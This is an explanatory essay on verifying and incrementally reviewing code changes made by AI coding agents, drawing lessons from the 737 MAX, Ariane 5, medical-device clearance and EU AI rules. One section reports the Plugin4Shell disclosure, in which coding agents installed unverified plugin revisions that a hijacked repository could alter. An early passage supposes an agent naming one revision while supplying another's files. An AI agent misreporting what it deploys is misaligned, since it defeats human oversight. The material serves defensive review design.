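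| Environment | Production | Using an approval meant for testing |
| Policy | Version 7, SHA-256 `c61d…08fa` | Applying rules that someone has since edited |
| Evidence | Digest of Monday's test report | Substituting results from another test run |
| Time and expiry | Monday 10:00 to the following Monday 10:00 | Relying on an approval after it has lapsed |

The record uses the branch's full name because Git allows a branch and a tag to share a short name. The repository needs its own entry because the same revision ID can exist in several repositories. SLSA's summary format has fields for the artifact, the policy and the time of verification, but not for an expiry date or a human approver. The company would therefore define its own predicate type and use it in an in-toto statement.

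The deployment system also needs expected values to compare with the record. SLSA describes two ways to obtain them. Under "trust on first use", the verifier accepts the first version it receives and raises an alert when a later one differs. This gives no protection if the first version was already bad. Under the other, the producer supplies the expected values through an authenticated channel, ideally one where no single person can change them. The billing company can do this in its deployment settings, which should list the approvers it accepts, the repository, the branch and the policy in force.

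Suppose someone asks the deployment system on Tuesday at 15:00 to release revision A, and someone else asks it to release revision B. Version 7 of the policy is still in force. For each request, the system fetches the files, computes their digests itself and looks up Monday's record.

| Check | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid and belongs to an accepted approver | Yes | Yes |
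| The log contains the record, and nobody has revoked it | Yes | Yes |
| The repository, branch and environment match | Yes | Yes |
| The policy digest matches the policy in force | Yes | Yes |
| The approval is in date | Yes | Yes |
| The computed commit ID matches the record | Yes, `a3f1…d1f4` | No, `5e20…7214` |
| **Result** | **Accept** | **Reject** |

Monday's record is genuine and nobody has altered it, so revision B passes every check except the last one. A system that verified the signature and skipped that comparison would ship the new retry code. A system that took the commit ID from the agent's deployment request would make the same mistake, because the agent could name revision A while supplying the files of revision B.

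This record covers only source code, so the company also needs provenance from its build platform that names revision A as the source. At Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to place a harmful file where customers downloaded the software. SLSA notes that provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build, but this would have helped only customers who checked the provenance.

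### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

In September 2026, researchers disclosed that four widely used coding agents had omitted the final comparison. Users extend these agents with plugins installed from online catalogs called marketplaces. A plugin runs with the agent's permissions, so it can often reach whatever the user can. *Plugin4Shell*, a report by AIR, which sells security products for agents, describes the danger of plugins that change after people begin to trust them. AIR had earlier counted 925 skills (packages of instructions for agents) whose repositories had been hijacked, affecting 134,000 agents.

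Marketplaces responded by pinning each plugin to a reviewed revision and recording that revision's full commit ID in the catalog. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line tool described a pinned installation as immune to later branch changes, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026). However, AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned revision without confirming that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make these tools install code that the review had not covered, and users had no sign that it differed from the pinned revision.

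The fix is for the agent to check which revision it actually received and stop the installation unless that revision matches the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line fix. The check has to be in the agent because the agent turns the pin into files on the user's machine. A marketplace can limit some cases by restricting where plugins come from, but AIR concludes that it can't restore the guarantee by itself. A company that had reviewed and pinned every plugin correctly was still exposed until it updated its agents.

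AIR told all four vendors in June 2026, and their responses differed:

- **Anthropic** fixed the problem in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17. Digital Matters found no mention of it in that version's release notes, so a team that reads the notes to decide which updates are urgent could easily have put this one off.
- **OpenAI** fixed it in version 0.146.0 of Codex and listed the new check in its public changelog. AIR verified the fix on August 12.
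- **Microsoft**, which owns GitHub, had shipped no fix for Copilot when Constantin reported on September 21. Digital Matters looked again on September 27 and found no changelog entry for one.
- **Google** told AIR on August 4 that it would not repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. It had begun moving consumer users to a replacement, Antigravity CLI, in June.

As of September 18, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities that many companies' scanning tools use. A company relying on those tools to find outdated software would probably have received no warning. It would have had to compare its installed versions of Claude Code and Codex with the fixed ones and, for the two agents without a fix, restrict which plugin sources its staff could add.

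## Reviewing only what changed

Monday's record identifies revision A exactly, so a reviewer who receives revision B can read just the lines that Tuesday's commit changed. Most code review already works this way.

Approving B after reading only those lines is an inference with four premises:

1. **The baseline met the requirement.** Revision A was acceptable, and not merely marked as approved.
2. **The difference is complete.** It contains everything that differs between A and B, and the comparison starts from A.
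3. **The review accounts for effects on unchanged parts.** The reviewer considered the old code whose behavior the new lines can alter.
4. **The rules are the same.** B has to meet the requirements that A met.

If all four premises hold, every part of B that the reviewer did not examine is identical to a part of A, behaves as it did there, and meets the same rules. B is then acceptable too, at least for requirements that a reviewer can check one part at a time. If a premise is false, B may still be fine, but the review is no longer a reason to think so.

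### When a premise is false

An error in the baseline can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose Monday's developer overlooked that the tax fix rounds refunds the wrong way. Tuesday's difference does not contain those lines, and no later difference will until someone edits them, so reviewers keep approving versions that contain the error.

Repeating a weak check does not help. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The code's author blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through, and a test using the reviewer's example passes from then on.

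Alenezi tested a procedure called REVAL, which stores the checks behind each "resolved" review concern and reruns them only when code they depend on changes. In simulated histories of small Python programs, REVAL reached the same verdict as rerunning every check at every revision in all 6,420 comparisons, with 34% fewer test runs. But both methods were limited by the checks they started with, and declared a concern resolved in 11% of the cases where it was still present, or 13% when the checks came only from the review comments.

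The second premise fails if the comparison starts from a revision that nobody has accepted. If the agent had pushed two commits on Tuesday and the reviewer had opened only the later one, the screen would have shown only the changes since the earlier commit, which would have shipped unread. The comparison can also miss changes to things outside the compared files that affect the program, such as a database setting or an outside library that the build system downloads afresh each time. The solution is to compare the versions identified by the two recorded digests and to list separately anything that affects the program but is not in the repository.

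The third premise fails later in Alenezi's example. The code's author moves the quantity check into a helper function, which correctly rejects zero. A later revision changes the helper so that zero gets through again, although the function the reviewer complained about has not changed. In the simulation, a policy of closing a concern after its first successful check caught none of these recurrences, which its design guarantees. REVAL caught 80% to 88% of them, depending on how Alenezi built the checks.

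The fourth premise is false for the billing change because version 8 of the policy now requires a payments reviewer, who has to read the tax fix as well as Tuesday's commit. The company has to apply a new rule to everything the rule covers, including old code. Comparing the two versions of the policy can still save a good deal of work, because the company doesn't have to repeat checks for unchanged rules.

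### Local and system-wide requirements

Some requirements are local, meaning that the whole system meets them whenever each part does. "Every request to the card processor has a time limit" is an example. If all the old requests had limits and the new one has a limit, the service complies, and the reviewer needs to read only the new lines.

Other requirements concern the system as a whole, and a series of changes that are each acceptable on their own can break them. Suppose the company forbids card numbers from reaching outside firms. One change adds the card number to an internal error report, which stays on the company's servers. A month later, another change sends error reports to a support contractor. Neither change, reviewed alone, shows a card number leaving the company. Checking an information flow requirement like this one means following the data through both changes.

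An agent's combined permissions raise a similar problem. Many companies do not let one account both add a supplier and pay that supplier's invoices. An agent might receive the first permission in March and the second in June, each for a good reason and with proper approval. The reviewer in June has to see the agent's full list of permissions to notice the conflict.

Cumulative load can exceed a limit even when the changes are unrelated. Suppose checkout must finish within 2 seconds and currently takes 1.7, and a rule allows each change to add at most 50 milliseconds. Ten changes of 40 milliseconds each satisfy that rule but bring checkout to 2.1 seconds.

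Incremental review can still handle many of these requirements if the record includes what the next reviewer needs. With a running total, the reviewer would have seen that the eighth change brought checkout time to 2.02 seconds and could have stopped it. For permissions, the reviewer can check the resulting list instead of the added line. Information flow is harder to check, but analysis programs can store a summary of what each procedure does with the data it receives. They can then combine the summaries instead of reading all the code again, though they may miss a violation if a summary is missing or outdated.

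### Choosing which tests to rerun

Researchers have studied how changes affect unchanged code most closely in regression testing, the practice of rerunning existing tests to see whether a change broke something that used to work. Running every test can take hours, so a regression test selection tool selects the tests that the change could affect. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), Rothermel and Harrold described a selection algorithm and proved that, under certain conditions, it is safe in the narrow sense that it selects every existing test that can expose a fault in the modified program.

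The algorithm starts with a record of the path each test took through the baseline. It represents the baseline and the new program as control flow graphs, which map the order in which statements can run, and follows the two graphs in parallel from the start. Wherever the next statements differ, it selects every test that took that step in the baseline.

Rothermel and Harrold illustrate this with a function that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file containing an invalid −1, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. The modified version adds a statement to the error-handling branch and removes one from the branch for valid numbers. The algorithm selects the two tests whose files contain numbers. It skips the empty-file test because it runs the same statements in both versions and so should give the same result.

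That last step also requires everything else to be the same. The proof assumes controlled regression testing, in which the team tests the new version under conditions equivalent to the old one's. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) lists the platform and the environment among the factors that must stay constant. If the tax rates that the billing service looks up had changed overnight, a skipped test could now fail even though the algorithm had worked correctly. The proof also assumes that every test passed on the baseline and that no test is obsolete, meaning that each test's expected result is still correct under the current specification. These assumptions closely match the premises of incremental review.

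The guarantee covers only tests that already exist. If the billing company has no test in which a card is declined, a safe tool can't select one for the new retry code. Rothermel and Harrold treat the need for new tests as a separate problem. They also note that no algorithm can be both safe and perfectly precise, so a safe tool will sometimes rerun tests that could not have failed.

Later tools differ mainly in how they find dependencies. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) describes two popular tools for Java programs. Ekstazi observes which classes (units of Java code) a test uses while it runs, and STARTS works this out from the code without running it. Celik, Vasic and colleagues (2017) built RTSLinux, which records through the operating system which files a test uses, so it works with any programming language. Some tools use machine learning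 to predict which tests matter, but a prediction can't provide the safety guarantee.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, measured how often test selection tools miss relevant tests in Python. For 500 commits from ten projects, they recorded which test files ran the changed code. Their own tool, NameRTS, starts by matching each use of a name to everything defined under that name, then removes unlikely matches. They compared it with BabelRTS, an existing tool that follows dependencies between files, and EkstaP, a more cautious file-based tool that they built for the comparison.

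| Tool | Test files skipped, on average | Commits with no affected test missed |
|---|---|---|
| NameRTS | 69.9% | 99.6% |
| BabelRTS | 28.4% | 76.6% |
| EkstaP | 7.4% | 100% |

A perfect tool would have skipped 80.7%. BabelRTS did worst on matplotlib, a charting library, because it looked for the source code in the wrong folder. It skipped 97.6% of matplotlib's test files and missed at least one affected test on 86% of the commits. A team that judged the tool by time saved would have considered this its best result.

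NameRTS missed affected tests on only two commits. In one, an earlier test had left data in memory that changed how a later test ran. In the other, an outside library called back into the project's code, and NameRTS does not analyze outside libraries. A person listing affected code by hand would probably overlook such connections too, so a review procedure should include explicit checks for them.

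### Findings that developers act on

The best evidence for incremental review comes from how Facebook's developers responded to the results of Infer, the company's static analysis tool, which looks for bugs in source code without running it. At first, Infer analyzed the entire Android codebase every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of them to developers, who fixed almost none, even though the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms.

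The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review. The fix rate rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same. Facebook put the recent rate at around 80% when it released Infer as open source. Developers explained that a comment during review reached them while they were already thinking about the code. It also usually concerned something they had just written, whereas an item on the nightly list might belong to someone who had left the company.

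These figures strongly support reporting problems while a change is under review, but they do not show that examining only the change finds as many problems. By default, Infer reported only issues that the change had introduced, so developers did not see older ones. It also depended on analyzing the full codebase. According to *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015), this nightly analysis could take more than four hours, and its stored results let Infer comment on a change within ten minutes.

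Facebook kept both kinds of analysis for Zoncolan, its tool for finding security flaws. Over six months, developers fixed 211 severe problems that Zoncolan found in changes under review and 122 that it found by analyzing the whole codebase. The full analysis covered about three times as many types of problem, so some or all of the 122 may have been types that the incremental check did not cover. Facebook still would not have found them with the incremental check alone.

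### What human reviewers notice

Reviewers give some parts of a change more attention than others. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a five-file change with one planted bug in the first file and another in the last. The researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One of the bugs left a boundary case out of a discount rule. Of the 56 participants who saw it in the first file, 34 found it, compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it in the last, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower in the last file. Position made no significant difference for the other bug, so the effect may depend on the kind of mistake. Most participants did not think position had affected them.

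The size of a change also matters, although the evidence is less clear. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a review comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held throughout, a file in an eleven-file pull request would have less than half the odds of a file in a two-file one.

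More than 60% of the files in pull requests of two or three files were later part of a bug fix, compared with 35% in pull requests of ten files and more than 59% in those with over twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. That would be a concern for incremental review, which makes differences as small as possible. However, the overall association between pull request size and later fixes was weak, and a later bug fix does not show that the reviewer could have caught the bug, so these figures do not justify a target of ten files. In the same study, files with comments were no less likely to need a later fix, so a busy discussion is poor evidence of a thorough review.

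Research on AI-written changes has plenty of data but little evidence on how well reviewers find bugs in them. *VeeReview* (2026) draws on a collection of 932,791 pull requests by AI agents in 116,211 repositories. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or about 11%, had no human comment, though someone may have read some of them without commenting.

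*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether reviewers consider code outside the change. Farrag used a program to search 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests for the names of existing code outside the change, and it found them in 6.5% of the comments. In one comment, on an agent's edit to documentation, the reviewer suggested featuring a different function that was already in the project. The true share is probably higher, because the program found only about 59% of such references in agent pull requests. These references were more common in larger repositories, and Farrag found no robust difference between agent and human pull requests in how strongly they increased with repository size.

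These comments show that reviewers sometimes use knowledge of the wider project when reviewing a small change. Most of the references pointed the author to something to reuse, follow or update, and they do not show that the reviewers checked how the change would affect the code they named. A company should not assume that reviewers will trace the effects of an agent's change unless it asks them to and gives them a list.

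### Ten changes and forty-five pairs

Suppose the agent makes ten changes to the billing service in a month, and a reviewer approves each one by reading only how it differs from the previous version. The number of pairs among *n* changes is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten changes form 45 pairs, and no review examined the two changes in any of those pairs together. Twenty changes would form 190 pairs.

Most pairs of changes probably can't cause trouble, and dependency analysis can rule many of them out. Two changes can interact if the code in one uses the code in the other, or if something else in the system depends on both. The second connection is easy to forget. For example, two functions may never call each other but still update the same customer's balance. A reviewer can set a pair aside only after ruling out both connections.

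If four of the ten changes concern card charges, three concern emailed receipts and three concern an internal report, and these areas share no code or data, only pairs within an area can interact. That leaves 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 pairs and rules out the other 33. But if the receipts print an amount that the charging code calculates, those two areas form a single group of seven changes with 21 pairs. With the three pairs from the report, the total is 24, so one connection doubles the number of pairs. Grouping changes this way does not help with cumulative limits, because unrelated changes can still together use up the two seconds allowed at checkout.

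Changes can also interact in groups of three or more, and ten changes allow 1,013 combinations of at least two. Reviewers don't have to check them all, because the version in production contains all ten changes. Comparing the version from before the first change with the version after the last lets one reviewer see every pair. But there is more to review at once, so each file is likely to get less attention.

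### A procedure for incremental review

An incremental review can make its premises explicit in four steps:

1. **Name the baseline.** Record its digest and the approval that the new review relies on. If the company later revokes that approval, it also has to reconsider every approval built on it.
2. **Show the whole difference.** Start from the named baseline, not from the latest push, and include changed settings and outside libraries. Put the riskiest files first and show which ones the reviewer has not opened.
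3. **List the unchanged parts that the change can affect.** A dependency tool can produce a first draft. The reviewer should then add connections that such tools miss, such as shared data, plugins and calls from outside libraries.
4. **Make a second comparison, with the last fully reviewed version.** Use it to check total permissions, information flow and cumulative load, which the difference from the latest version can't show.

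For Thursday's deployment, the baseline is revision A, the difference is Tuesday's commit, and the list of affected parts should include the tax calculation.

If the last full review of the billing service was in March, the second comparison covers everything the agent and its human colleagues have changed since then. The reviewer should check what the service can now access, where its data goes and how long checkout takes, but does not need to study every line again. Each approved change makes this comparison longer, and eventually it will be too long for anyone to read carefully. The company then needs a new full review as the baseline.

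## Deciding when a full review is due again

The billing company can decide in advance what should prompt a full review. If it waits until the comparison with March is too long to read, reviewers will already have skimmed that comparison several times. Six triggers are common, and each misses different cases.

| Trigger | Example for the billing service | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A full review every six months | Reviewers repeat the work even if little has changed | A dangerous change made the day after a review can wait six months |
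| Number of changes | A full review after 50 merged changes | Corrected typos use up the allowance | One change can matter more than the other 49 |
| Distance from the last full review | A third of the code differs from March's version | Someone has to choose and maintain a measure | Anything the measure leaves out |
| New use | The service starts charging customers in another country | Someone has to keep track of how people use the service | Uses that shift gradually, without an announcement |
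| Changed rule | The company issues version 8 of its policy | One edit can make many reviews due at once | Dangers that no rule addresses yet |
| Newly found fault | Refunds turn out to round the wrong way | Releases may have to stop during the search for similar faults | Everything that has not gone wrong yet |

Software can apply the first two without judgment, but a limit that suits people may not suit an agent. Developers who merge five changes a week reach the fiftieth after ten weeks. An agent that merges ten a day reaches it in five days, and a company that can't do a full review every week will raise the limit or start ignoring it.

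A changed rule or a new fault often calls for a full review of only part of the system. Version 8 of the policy concerns the code that charges cards, so reviewing the code that emails receipts can wait. After finding the refund error, the company should also recheck other approvals that relied on the same reviewer or tests, since whatever let this error through may have let others through.

The company can better judge when a full review is due by how much has changed since the last one than by how much time has passed, but the amount of change is hard to measure. Aviation regulators have tried to measure it for decades, and their best-known failure involved a change that looked small.

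### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it by amending the formal design approval, or type certificate, that covered the previous generation, the 737 NG. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Much of the report concerns the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

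Boeing first added MCAS to the 737 MAX for tight turns at high speed. It analyzed single and multiple failures using revision C of the software requirements, in which the table of values that MCAS used covered only high speeds. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behavior near a stall, so Boeing added low-speed values in revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C.

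Boeing had considered whether the old analysis still applied and had three reasons for keeping it:

- It judged high speed to be the critical case, so adding low speeds did not seem to require a new assessment.
- It concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each.
- It had already analyzed what it considered the worst failure of the sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In that scenario one side's reading was lost and the other side's was wrong. The result was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

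The third reason is the easiest to mistake for good practice, because analyzing the worst case seems cautious. That analysis does not show whether a lesser failure has become more dangerous. With MCAS installed, one faulty sensor could trigger the nose-down movement, and the panel found that the worst-case analysis could not identify the hazards of single sensor failures.

The design also relied on pilots reacting quickly. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. By then the stabilizer would have moved only a little over one degree. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. JATR found no studies that supported the guidance, and several in which pilots took much longer.

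The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review for a different reason. US rules required Boeing to assess each change and the areas affected by it. MCAS did not affect the sensors, which were the same as on the 737 NG, but it acted on their readings. The panel therefore recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

That recommendation would improve the list of affected parts in an ordinary code review. For Tuesday's commit, a dependency tool might list the code that uses the new retry function. The list should also include what the function relies on, such as the card processor's message that a payment has failed. If that message is sometimes wrong, the new service might charge the card twice, whereas the old one would only have told the customer that the card was declined.

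No single document described MCAS as a complete function. Many of the papers Boeing submitted were revisions of papers for the 737 NG, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them, and different groups at the FAA learned about different parts. Boeing also reused parts of the older aircraft's safety assessment without sufficient evaluation. The FAA first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

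During certification, MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function either.

The panel believed that if FAA technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The panel made this judgment in hindsight, but its members included regulators from several countries and FAA staff who had not worked on the certification.

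JATR also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards the changed aircraft had to meet. It considered the process effective for reviewing separate changes but inadequate for assessing their cumulative effects, how systems work together and how people use them. Better compliance would therefore not have fixed these weaknesses. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

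A count of changes would have recorded the extension of MCAS to low speeds as one edited table. Of the six triggers, new use fits this case best, but it works only if someone recognizes the use as new. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The designers should therefore not be the only people who decide whether a full review is due.

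### The US changed product rule

Boeing and the FAA followed rules known as the changed product rule. Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that changed a certified aircraft, for example by fitting a different engine, had to apply for a new type certificate. This added little work because safety standards hardly changed from year to year. Once the standards began to change quickly, the requirement became a burden, and regulators limited it to extensive changes to the aircraft.

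Manufacturers then improved old designs for decades. The problem, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), was that each model could differ little from the one before but considerably from the original, without ever having to meet all the newer standards. The same drift builds up when reviewers read only the latest change.

The FAA did not respond by requiring a full review after every change. It argued that applying new standards to unaffected parts could be unreasonably expensive and could make an aircraft less safe, because redesigning a part that works can introduce new problems. It also gave weight to service history, seeing little sense in changing a well-understood design with a good record just to meet a newer standard. It made exceptions where the standard was written to correct a fault in that design, or where the past experience did not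 apply.

The rule has three levels:

| Size of the change | What the manufacturer generally has to show |
|---|---|
| Substantial | The whole product meets current standards, under a new type certificate |
| Significant | The change and the areas it affects meet current standards |
| Not significant | The change and the areas it affects meet earlier standards |

*Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines a change as substantial if it is so extensive that it needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". This definition is almost circular, because it requires a full review when a change is big enough to need one. JATR found that the official guidance concentrated on large structural changes and did not count changes in software or in the crew's role as substantial. FAA officials also disagreed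 about how to apply the rule.

The test for a significant change is more useful. eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* requires the FAA to consider a change together with all previous relevant changes to the design, so a manufacturer can't keep a large change from counting as significant by splitting it into small ones. A change is automatically significant if it doesn't keep the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

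The last of these comes close to describing MCAS. JATR found that adding MCAS had invalidated assumptions about how crews would respond to certain sensor failures, although it did not argue that this alone made the change legally significant. A trigger based on assumptions can catch a small edit with large consequences if someone has written the assumptions down.

The rule also sets a time limit on applications. An application to change a large airliner lasts five years, and one for most other products lasts three. If the FAA has not approved the change by then, the applicant has to file again or extend the application. Either option requires a later date for deciding which standards count as current, so a slow project cannot keep old standards indefinitely. Approved designs have no such limit and can stay in production for decades without a scheduled full review.

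### Measuring distance from a full review

A law passed after the 737 MAX crashes led the FAA to set up a committee on the changed product rule. Most of its recommendations came from industry members, so they reflect what manufacturers find workable. CPR ARC's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) sets out two reference points that software reviewers could also use. The committee would judge whether a change is significant against the baseline product, which is the version the manufacturer is changing. It would judge whether the change is substantial against the reference type design, a version for which the manufacturer has shown that the entire product complies.

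For large airliners, the committee proposed treating a change, or an accumulation of changes, as substantial if it affects at least three of five characteristics:

1. The main physical configuration or overall construction, such as a move from wings mounted low on the body to wings mounted high.
2. The airframe, for example a body more than 40% longer, a wing more than 30% larger, or wings swept back by over 5 degrees more or less.
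3. Systems that perform critical functions, if the accumulated changes extensively affect how they fit together or how the crew uses them.
4. The engines, if the new ones work on a different principle.
5. Thrust or maximum take-off weight, if either changes by more than 45%.

Numerical thresholds make decisions more consistent, but they also let designers stay just below them. An airliner that grew 39% longer and 44% heavier, with a wing 29% larger, would cross none of those three limits. At the other extreme, MCAS was a small piece of software that could affect at most the third characteristic, and it would not have triggered a full review under these thresholds.

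A limit on how far a design may depart from the original can also discourage improvements. For smaller aircraft, CPR ARC found several approved engine replacements that raised horsepower by 73% to 188% over the original design, far above the proposed 45% limit. In some cases, the extra power helps an aircraft climb clear of obstacles. The committee wanted exceptions for changes that increase safety.

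The sharpest disagreement was over when a later version of an aircraft could become the new reference. A group of international regulators proposed allowing this only if the whole aircraft met every current standard. The committee replied that this would discourage manufacturers from seeking a full assessment before they had to. It proposed allowing some older standards if the design still met the safety objectives of the newest ones.

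Both sides have a point, and a software company faces the same choice. Managers will put off a full review if it has to bring ten-year-old code up to every current rule, but a review that excuses too much no longer provides a sound baseline. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers record exceptions, each with a reason and an owner, and to show them to everyone who later relies on the review.

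CPR ARC would also close a loophole by having the FAA evaluate modifications to an aircraft as a single change when they can only be installed together. If an agent splits one feature into six pull requests, perhaps because it was told to keep them small, reviewers should likewise assess the feature as a whole.

The committee revised its advice in *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026). It now recommends that later amendments to the safety standards should not affect whether a change counts as significant, but that earlier design changes still should. These recommendations have not become law. They would separate two triggers that the current rule combines, distance and changed rules. A company that separates them makes it clearer why a review is due, but it needs another way to make sure that new rules are applied to old work.

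### Ariane 5 and unchanged software

Measuring how far a product has changed does not detect changes in its surroundings. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on June 4, 1996. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never reached that limit. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the number became too large. The guidance unit treated this as a hardware fault and shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engines'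 nozzles, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

Ariane 4's engineers had noticed that seven such conversions could overflow. They protected only four, to save computing time, because they believed the other three values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4. For Ariane 5, the project partners agreed to leave the new rocket's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements, so the unit's tests did not reveal that the margin was gone.

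The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while so that a late hold in the countdown would not cause a long delay. The board presumed that the engineers kept it on Ariane 5 because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The FAA makes a similar argument about well-understood designs, but its exception also applies here, because flights on Ariane 4 could not show how the software would behave on Ariane 5's flight path.

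The board recommended switching the function off at lift-off, checking the assumptions about the range of each value, and testing the guidance system with realistic flight paths and as much real equipment as possible. Requiring a full review for each new use would have helped, if the record stated the conditions under which the software had been safe. Comparing digests or counting changes would not have helped, because the approved calculation flew unchanged.

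### Medical devices and chains of comparison

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the US reach the market through a form of incremental review called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Manufacturers therefore do not have to repeat clinical trials for every minor improvement.

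A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one, and so on back to devices sold before the law took effect in 1976. Such a chain may contain no full review at all. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip back through dozens of earlier devices over about five decades. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. We can't tell from one case how often long chains cause harm.

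Recall figures are also easy to misread. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had gone through 510(k) clearance. But far more devices use that route than the stricter one, so its high share of recalls does not mean that a high proportion of its devices are recalled. Some recalls also come from manufacturing errors that no review of the design would have caught. The figures do show that devices cleared by comparison can still have serious faults.

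AI devices put extra strain on this system because their developers may want to retrain them often. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

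Suppose software that looks for broken bones in X-rays has a plan that lets its maker retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan has to specify what each new version is compared with. If each version's fracture detection rate may be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, ten updates could lower the rate by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the one the FDA authorized prevents this. The plan also does not cover a new use, such as reading children's scans when the authorization covers only adults.

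A company could write a similar plan for its AI agent. The plan might allow updates to a list of tax rates, require a fixed set of test purchases after each update, and require a new review if any total differs from an independent calculation. This approach suits changes the company can describe in advance, so it would not cover Tuesday's retry change, which nobody expected.

### When an AI model changes

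AI developers release new versions of their models often, and a thorough safety evaluation can take weeks, so they want to rely on an earlier evaluation when a new model is close enough to one they have already tested.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers skip certain steps, such as evaluation by outside experts, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, a new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and no known difference in its design or safeguards is likely to raise the risk. The reference model must generally have completed the code's full process, unless it was on the market before the code existed. This requirement guards against the long chains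 of comparisons that formed under 510(k).

The short capability tests are the weakest part. A model can score the same as its predecessor and still behave differently when it has new tools or more time to work, so the code also covers such differences. The developer makes this judgment first, much as Boeing decided for itself that extending the system to low speeds required no new assessment.

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification" once the Act's rules for them apply. A substantial modification is a change that was not planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, even if the system keeps learning after its release. This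 approach is similar to the FDA's change plans, and it directly covers new uses.

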